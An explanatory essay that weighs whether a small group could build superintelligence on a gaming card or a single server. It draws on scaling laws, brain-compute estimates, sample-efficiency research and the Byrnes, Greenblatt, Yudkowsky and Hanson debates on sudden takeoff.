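# Can a Small Group Build Superintelligence on Ordinary Hardware, and Does Compute or Data Limit AI Progress?

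## What building an AI system uses up, and how researchers measure it

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. The companies that have come nearest, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train their systems in data centres with hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People who study AI disagree about whether anyone could build superintelligence with far less. The answer matters to governments because they can find and monitor a large data centre much more easily than a few people with an ordinary computer. A related dispute is whether computing power (usually called "compute") or data will do more to limit the big laboratories' progress over the next few years.

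A small group here means anything from one hobbyist to a few dozen researchers, with no access to a large cluster (thousands of chips wired together for one job). Ordinary hardware means either a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which costs roughly two thousand dollars, or one server with eight data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100. The server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which a start-up or a university department can afford.

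### Running, training and discovering

"Building" an AI can mean running a model, training one, or discovering how to make one, and each needs a different amount of hardware. Running an existing model takes running compute, which is enough memory to hold the model and enough operations per second to get answers in a reasonable time. Training produces the model, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Discovering how to make a model takes research compute, which is the operations used in all the experiments, including failed ones, that people run to learn what kind of training works.

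People routinely run models they could never have trained, because some developers publish open-weight models that anyone with the hardware can download. Similarly, a team can train a model using a published recipe that it could never have afforded to discover. Following a year behind the leader therefore costs much less than being first, because the leader has already paid for the research. The follower can read about the method, buy better chips and train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is known as distillation.

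Research compute is the hardest to estimate from outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI, has tried to estimate it for OpenAI and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It takes a firm's spending on compute over some period and subtracts the estimated cost of the final training runs for models the firm released about a quarter later. The remainder is roughly what the firm spent on experiments.

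### Predicting text, and the score for it

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats the process with more text. A large training run covers trillions of tokens.

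The key measure is the pretraining loss, which is calculated on text the model has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model's average uncertainty is that of a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

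Loss does not measure the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems with automatic tests, and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, although adding compute to pretraining also continued to help. The formulas below describe pretraining only. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, considers the relation between compute and loss cleanest at that stage and notes that the field has not agreed on an equivalent for later stages.

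### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The totals are so large that researchers write them with exponents. The number 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times that.

The size of a training run follows from what happens to each parameter. When one token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters does about 2N operations per token. In training, the program must then work backwards to find how a change in each parameter would have changed the error, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. For D tokens the total is

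C ≈ 6 × N × D

The derivation comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). It leaves out some smaller terms, mainly the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones, which is minor unless the passages are very long. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N counts only the parameters in use.

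Running a finished model with N parameters needs only the forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token. Training takes three times as many operations per token. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 20 billion operations for each token it writes, and a gaming card can do that thousands of times a second. The usual obstacle to running a big model at home is the card's limited memory.

### How large a model, and how much text

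In the compute equation, a given amount of compute fixes the product of N and D, but not either one separately. The same compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on a lot. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, advised using nearly all extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

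Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million parameters to over 16 billion, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the training schedule used in the earlier experiments. Training normally adjusts a model in smaller and smaller steps as it nears the end. The 2020 team had used one schedule for every run, so a score taken partway through came from a model that had not yet had its smallest steps. This made short training look worse than it had to and tilted the result towards bigger models.

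DeepMind then tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their runs, the best-known scaling law in the field:

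L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from a limited amount of training text. α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected |
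|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling* without access to the raw results. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the published formula did not fit them. The original fitting program had averaged its errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed. Rounding β to two decimals had made the fit even worse. The original constants imply a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla and supported by the DeepMind team's two other methods.

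Twenty tokens per parameter has since become the standard rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the rule holds at very different scales because α and β are nearly equal. The rule is only approximate, since the corrected B has a standard error of about 1,300 and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in one of those two supporting methods.

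With the corrected constants, the formula explains why Chinchilla beat Gopher. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, of which 0.13 comes from too little text and 0.05 from too few parameters. For Chinchilla it predicts 1.97, with about 0.08 from each. The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. When a developer divides each amount of compute optimally between parameters and text, the part of the loss above E is proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), here about −0.18, so halving that part takes nearly fifty times the compute.

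Laboratories nevertheless deliberately train well past 20 tokens per parameter, because the rule minimises training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the models far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained, to get a small model that takes less compute to run. By the corrected formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or some 104 per parameter, to match its loss. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but generating each token would take half as much. The savings would exceed the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion generated tokens, which is not many for a popular service.

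With the same constants, though, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it was trained on. The constants come from one training method and one collection of text from 2022. Better methods and better text change them, so this limit does not necessarily rule out running a powerful model on a gaming card.

### One gaming card against a frontier run

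Manufacturers quote a chip's peak speed, but no training run reaches it. Utilisation is the useful model arithmetic done per second divided by that peak, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-organised run. An RTX 4090 has a peak of about 165 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it delivers about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 31.5 million seconds in a year. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so one card would need about ten thousand years to do it.

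Frontier models (the most capable at a given date) have since used more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that their training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million.

The newest evidence, however, points to smaller training runs than many people had assumed. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-led the 2020 scaling study, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some much less, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, that the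 figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov observes that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Before that disclosure, an outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Such guesses multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. In this case, 200,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. An error in the number of chips or months changes the result by the same proportion.

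An eight-chip H100 server performs about 10²³ FLOP a year in 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. The waiting times for the two sizes of ordinary hardware are as follows.

| Training run | FLOP | One RTX 4090 | One eight-H100 server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 6 × 10²³ | 280 years | 6 years |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 years | 200 years |
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 48,000 years | 1,000 years |
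| Grok 4 (2025), estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 240,000 years | 5,000 years |

These times underestimate how long the small machines would take, because they count only arithmetic, and a model on this scale would not fit in either machine's memory during training. At the other extreme, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. In a year, at 20 tokens per parameter, the gaming card could train a model of about 4 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, if memory allowed, and the server could train one of about 29 billion parameters on 580 billion tokens.

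Research looks more feasible for a small group. Hoffmann and colleagues found their rule by three methods, one of which used training runs at nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A single RTX 4090 could complete a run at the smallest budget in about a day and one at the largest in a year and a half. The eight-chip server would need eleven days for the largest. The rule correctly predicted how to train Chinchilla, which used nearly two hundred times the largest of those budgets. A small group could have made at least part of that discovery, but it could not have trained Chinchilla in any reasonable time to check that the rule held at full size.

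### Effective compute

A better method gets more out of the same number of FLOP, and a FLOP count doesn't measure that improvement. Epoch AI defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given ability, whether the fall comes from better algorithms or better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from software progress. If a new method gets the old result with a quarter of the FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP using the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, measured against the old method.

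The change from the 2020 advice to the Chinchilla rule was a gain of this sort, and it came only from dividing the compute budget differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the change cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 for one on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that its benefit grows with the amount of compute used, so a hobbyist who adopted it would get the smaller saving.

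Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold software progress a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. Training GPT-4 took about ten thousand times the computing that one card can do in a year. Tenfold annual progress would close that gap in four years, and twofold progress would close it in about thirteen. But if much of the measured progress depends on scale, a single card would get only part of it, and closing the gap would take longer. Large laboratories also apply the same gains to far bigger machines, so a group that matched GPT-4 this way would still be behind newer models.

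### When one input holds back the rest

The binding constraint on progress is the resource that would help most if there were a little more of it. Finding it requires knowing how far the inputs can replace each other. Suppose AI research needs two inputs, researchers and chips, and a laboratory with one unit of each makes one unit of progress a year. Now suppose the number of researchers rises a hundredfold, perhaps because AI systems do their work, while the number of chips stays the same.

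If researchers and chips are perfect substitutes, progress might be the average of the two, (100 + 1)/2, or about 50 units a year. The shortage of chips hardly matters, because researchers can replace experiments with careful thought. If researchers and chips are strict complements, progress equals the smaller input, so it stays at 1. Only more chips would help, because 99 of the 100 researchers are waiting for a machine.

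Economists cover the cases in between with one formula. With R for researchers and K for chips, progress is

Y = (½R^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ to 1 gives the average of the two inputs, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the smaller one. At ρ = −1, the hundredfold increase in researchers yields only 1.98 units of progress, and no number of researchers would bring it to 2. Much of the disagreement about what automated research could achieve is about the value of ρ, which nobody has measured well.

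In the loss formula, more text can make up for fewer parameters, and more parameters for less text, but only up to a point. A model with half of Chinchilla's parameters matched its loss with 2.6 times the text, but no amount of text was enough for a model with fewer than 11 billion parameters to match it. Similarly, if a developer has only 1.4 trillion tokens and uses each of them once, the text penalty stays at 0.075 however large the model grows, and past a certain size more compute barely lowers the loss.

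Whether compute or data limits pretraining depends on how much text is available relative to the compute. Under the rule of equal growth, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model of 1 trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that one of 10 trillion would need 216 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether people have written that much text worth training on. A group with one gaming card is limited by compute, since the 83 billion tokens it could process in a year are less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

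## The human brain as evidence that little hardware can be enough

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, less than a twentieth of what an RTX 4090 draws at full load. Brains can do science, run companies and design computers, so a small device can do these things. If a brain also performs no more arithmetic per second than a gaming card, then AI developers need large clusters mostly because their algorithms are poor, and a small group with a better algorithm could manage without a cluster.

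Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, worked this argument out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI as capable as a person. Byrnes sets a high standard for AGI, requiring it to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that people have known how to build such AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient. He then estimates the compute needed to run this AI, which would equal a brilliant person but not far exceed one.

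### Counting the brain's operations

Neurons signal to each other across junctions called synapses, using brief electrical pulses called spikes. Byrnes starts from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of Carlsmith's methods multiplies the number of synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) by the spikes reaching each one per second (0.1 to 1) and by the arithmetic needed to reproduce each spike's effect (1 to 100 FLOP). The result ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

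Byrnes uses lower numbers at each step. He traces the estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding, and prefers 10¹⁴. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events per second. He counts one FLOP per event because, on one plausible account, synapses in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) do the equivalent of a few logical ANDs and ORs.

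Byrnes then argues for lowering the estimate further. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes thousands of times as much work. Copying neurons one by one would be like simulating the calculator. Programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip, and Byrnes guesses that this would reduce the computation by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he gives no justification for that number. He doesn't need the reduction, because even without it the total is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ in 32-bit arithmetic and twice that in 16-bit.

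The discount depends on someone understanding the algorithm. In a later addition, Byrnes mentions the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced the console perfectly struggled on a PC a thousand times faster, while rougher programs had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Their programmers knew which details of the console they could ignore, but nobody knows which details of the cortex can be ignored.

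### How much a brain remembers

A card also has to store the AI's knowledge, and the brain seems to have much more memory than a card. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 100 terabytes, the memory of more than four thousand RTX 4090s.

Byrnes thinks the synapses hold far less information than that. He guesses that GPT-3, compressed to 100 gigabytes, still contained about a hundred times as much language and general knowledge as any person, which would put a person's knowledge of this kind at around 10¹⁰ bits. He assigns this knowledge to about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store about 10¹¹ bits, or about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about that much. It would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the card could read all of it 100 times a second.

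On these grounds, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. He raised his ceiling from 10 to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone might come to 3 gigabytes, and Peek also remembered phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes also conceded that he had confused the useful information in a brain with its storage capacity. A learner may need a great deal of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses until there is enough evidence to choose one. He kept his probabilities, saying that he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes does not fit on the card, so his case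 now depends more on his suggestion that most memories are dormant at any moment, which would let a program keep them in slower storage.

In the comments, Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, made the most technical objection. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, full blocks of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, so a card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero, and Cannell put the real requirement at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program that skipped the zeros would have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes a second from memory, a hundred times what the card can deliver. Cannell thought that storing the same knowledge more compactly would not help, because using it would then take more computation.

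Byrnes responded with the example of GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process and learn from one token, while the language areas of the cortex perform about 3 × 10¹² operations in the third of a second that a thought might take. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter puts GPT-3 closer to 10¹² FLOP per token, which makes the gap threefold rather than tenfold, and nobody knows whether one token is equivalent to one thought. The comparison suggests that compact storage need not require a prohibitive amount of computation, but it cannot show that a compact version of everything else the cortex does is possible.

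### Lower and higher guesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given much lower hardware estimates than Byrnes. He has said that a superintelligence could probably achieve human-equivalent thought on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers managed it on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work.

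Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim, and the one about the 286 faces two simple objections. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second contains about nine million pixels a second, and the chip ran at around ten million clock ticks a second, so it had only about one tick to process each pixel. It could also address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows about the world.

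Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued more carefully in 2018 that a system no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could conceivably outdo people at science. He drew on the example of chess, which people thought used all of a player's intelligence until computers played it well. A network much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human player. According to Byrnes, such a network has under 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano also thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, though nobody knows how much better.

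A high estimate comes from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, whose median was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thinks this is at least three thousand times too high. He suspects the forecasters were imagining a very large language model that passes an easier test than his.

### The compute in a childhood

These are all estimates of the compute needed to run a brain. Multiplying the brain's speed by the length of a childhood gives an estimate for training. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a brain performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP while becoming a competent engineer. That is a tenth of Chinchilla's training compute and about one three-hundredth of GPT-4's.

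The table applies the same calculation to each estimate. The number of cards is based on their peak 16-bit speed, and the training times on 40% utilisation.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Source of the estimate | RTX 4090s to run it | FLOP in 20 years | Training time, one RTX 4090 | Training time, eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 1 | 6 × 10²¹ | 3 years | 3 weeks |
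| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper bound | 1 | 6 × 10²² | 30 years | 8 months |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | 6 | 6 × 10²³ | 300 years | 6 years |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's range; Cannell | 600 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 30,000 years | 600 years |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Metaculus median | 1,800 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 90,000 years | 1,900 years |

A small group could train such a system on one server within a year only if the brain does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, or if an AI could learn the same things with much less computing than a child. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes claims that a single gaming card would be enough to train and run such a system. He expects the next kind of AI to need a thousandth of the training compute that language models took in 2022. Measured against GPT-4, that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take ten years on one card or about ten weeks on the server. In a footnote, he says that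 training on one card might take many months and that he really expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. His realistic case is therefore the small server, with the gaming card closer to a minimum.

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the childhood figure, yet GPT-3 could not do an engineer's job. Either the brain does more computation than Byrnes thinks, or it achieves more with the same amount. The second explanation seems more likely, because GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person reads or hears while growing up.

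### A child's words and a model's tokens

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, compares the amount of language data that people and AI models learn from in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, between a hundred thousand and a million times as much. People are far more sample-efficient, meaning they need far less data to acquire a skill.

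People also see, hear and touch things, so counting words understates what a child takes in. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) estimates that a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes, roughly fifteen times the information in the largest openly described text collections. But Byrnes and Patel both point out that people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. Since sight makes up nearly all of the sensory total, sensory data can't explain much of the difference.

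Prior knowledge matters more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game, so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster. Completion times rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours also draws on years of experience with moving objects, and a language model trained on many programming languages can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example. Prior knowledge explains much of the gap on single tasks, but it does less to explain how a child acquires general knowledge in the first place.

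Size might explain some of the rest, because larger models learn more from each token. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at around 5 trillion parameters. Using the Chinchilla formula, however, Patel found that even a model with infinitely many parameters would need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss. With the corrected constants, the saving is about sevenfold, which is tiny beside a factor of a hundred thousand. But the formula describes only one way of training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes another, in which hugely oversized networks take very large learning steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered set of data. If brains work like that, we can infer little about them from the Chinchilla formula.

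A small group may still need a lot of compute even if its AI can learn from little data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most known ways to learn more from each example, such as practising inside a learned simulation of the world or replaying old experience, require extra computation. It concludes that training a human-level AI would probably take at least a thousand times what the best consumer graphics card can do, although the finished system might run on one.

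Byrnes replied that he based his low estimate mainly on how much computing the brain seems to do, and that sample efficiency was a side issue. He argued that if current methods were good enough, someone could give a general learning program the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then teach it to drive in thirty hours, but nobody can do this. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

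### Evolution's share of the work

In the brain's example, childhood can also be seen as the short last stage of a very long training run. Ajeya Cotra included this possibility in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which forecast when AI would match people by comparing the compute available with several biological benchmarks, or "anchors". *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors report* describes the evolution anchor as the computation done by all animals since the first ones with neurons. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives the total as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's own figure was nearer 10⁴¹. Nearly all of this computation comes from nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber other animals.

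Even the smaller figure is 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. If finding the brain's algorithm took that much compute, no company could do it, let alone a small group.

The anchor is best understood as an upper limit, because researchers have advantages that evolution lacked. Evolution tested each change by letting animals live and breed, and it selected for survival rather than skill at mathematics or engineering. Researchers can reason about why a design fails, and they can study the finished brain.

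The result of evolution's search is also compact. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Patel argues that it has no room for anything like the trained parameters of a frontier model, which take up terabytes. What evolution found must be closer to a learning rule, a rough wiring plan and a set of innate drives such as curiosity and hunger. Discovering these might take a lot of compute, but once they were published, anyone could copy them easily. The evolution anchor is therefore relevant to how much compute the research needs, and thus to whether a small group could build superintelligence first, but it is much less relevant to whether a small group could follow.

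Cotra's forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. Alexander attributes this mainly to effective compute, which grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold Cotra expected, largely because algorithms improved faster than a study of image recognition had suggested. With the newer numbers, a related model gives 2030. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Progress since 2020 has come from larger clusters and a steady run of improvements. Yudkowsky had criticised the report for leaving out the possibility of a wholly new approach that would make its calculations irrelevant, but no such approach has appeared so far.

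### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually find a much simpler and more powerful learning algorithm. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one algorithm repeated across 100 million small units. The same design lets people learn language, vision and movement, and it let them invent farming and rockets without any change to the design.

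"Foom" is slang for a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks the leap would take 0 to 30 person-years of research after the new approach first does something impressive. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which language models cross the same gap after millions of person-years of work, most of it by AI. He expects the leap to take at most two calendar years. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and governments that watched only the large data centres would miss them. He guesses that the new approach will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

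Byrnes expects such a short step because he thinks a brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, whereas language models get their abilities by imitating human text. In his view, imitation brings quick success but then levels off near existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would look useless for a long time, but whatever got it to human level would also take it further. He compares it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself and needed little extra work to go from skilled to unbeatable.

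Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputed this in a reply. He argued that before anyone has the efficient version of a new algorithm, somebody will have an inefficient version that needs perhaps a thousand times as much compute, and groups with large clusters can run that version first. He therefore expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also estimated that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more compute, which a large laboratory can obtain much more easily than a small group.

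Another commenter argued that evolution can only build on changes that are useful in themselves, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements, perhaps twenty, each of which would make an AI somewhat better. A third replied that engineers developed the steam engine in stages that each worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes's sudden leap is plausible if researchers copy the brain piece by piece, but Greenblatt's gradual version is more likely if they keep building on methods that already work.

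### Whether one small project could pull ahead

This argument is older than language models. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single project could find a few deep insights, build an AI able to improve its own design, and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He pointed to human evolution, which took people to the moon with brains not very different from a chimpanzee's.

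Hanson replied that farming and industry also greatly sped up growth, but no single town or firm kept the gains to itself, because methods spread and producers traded. He thought useful intelligence consists of many tools and a lot of knowledge, so no single insight would be worth more than all the rest. A project in a basement would have to develop for itself the tools and knowledge that others get by sharing.

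Language models have so far developed more as Hanson expected. They depend on huge amounts of written knowledge, several companies have stayed close together, and Patel reports an Epoch AI estimate that openly published models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Christiano has cited Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group would get there first as a reason to doubt his judgement. Byrnes accepts that language models developed this way but thinks the next approach won't. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects a sudden leap even if the AI does nothing to improve itself.

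Hanson's side has trouble explaining why humans are so far ahead of chimpanzees. *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argues that brains are already close to efficient and that progress is mostly smooth. One commenter objected that the same reasoning would have ruled out humans pulling so far ahead of other animals. Another took a middle position, expecting a hundredfold improvement from software over six to twelve months, after which slow and expensive hardware changes would hold up progress.

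### Finding the algorithm

Byrnes accepts that nobody has the algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the layers of the cortex, and only toy simulations based on them. He compares the missing algorithm to a mathematical proof that looks elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. Language models in large data centres might find it before a person in a basement does, but Byrnes expects them to be at most a helpful tool in the search.

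*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) lists the main steps towards today's models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the transformer in 2017, human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The last few arrived two to seven years apart, so if one more is needed, it may not take many decades.

Not all of these steps took large machines. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer trained their biggest version in three and a half days on one computer with eight graphics chips. Byrnes thinks the crucial work will again come from researchers who test small models and publish the results. But a method can look good in a small test and lose its advantage in a larger one, or look useless until somebody scales it up. If the right algorithm looks useless at small scale, people with small machines may already have tried it and rejected it.

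Investors have backed several companies that are looking for a better way for AI to learn. The games programmer John Carmack raised $20 million for Keen Technologies in 2022. Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train capable models on far less data, started in January 2026 with $180 million. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs in March 2026 to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. Most of these small teams have large budgets. $180 million would buy several hundred eight-chip servers at a few hundred thousand dollars each.

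The published results surveyed in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* are encouraging but narrow. EfficientZero V2, a program that plans ahead inside a learned model of a game, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It did very badly in games that reward patient exploration, scoring 100 in *Private Eye* against about 70,000 for people. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the real game during training, and outperformed earlier systems that used a hundred times more data. The gains are much smaller for language. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on patterns generated by simple artificial rules, and it then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

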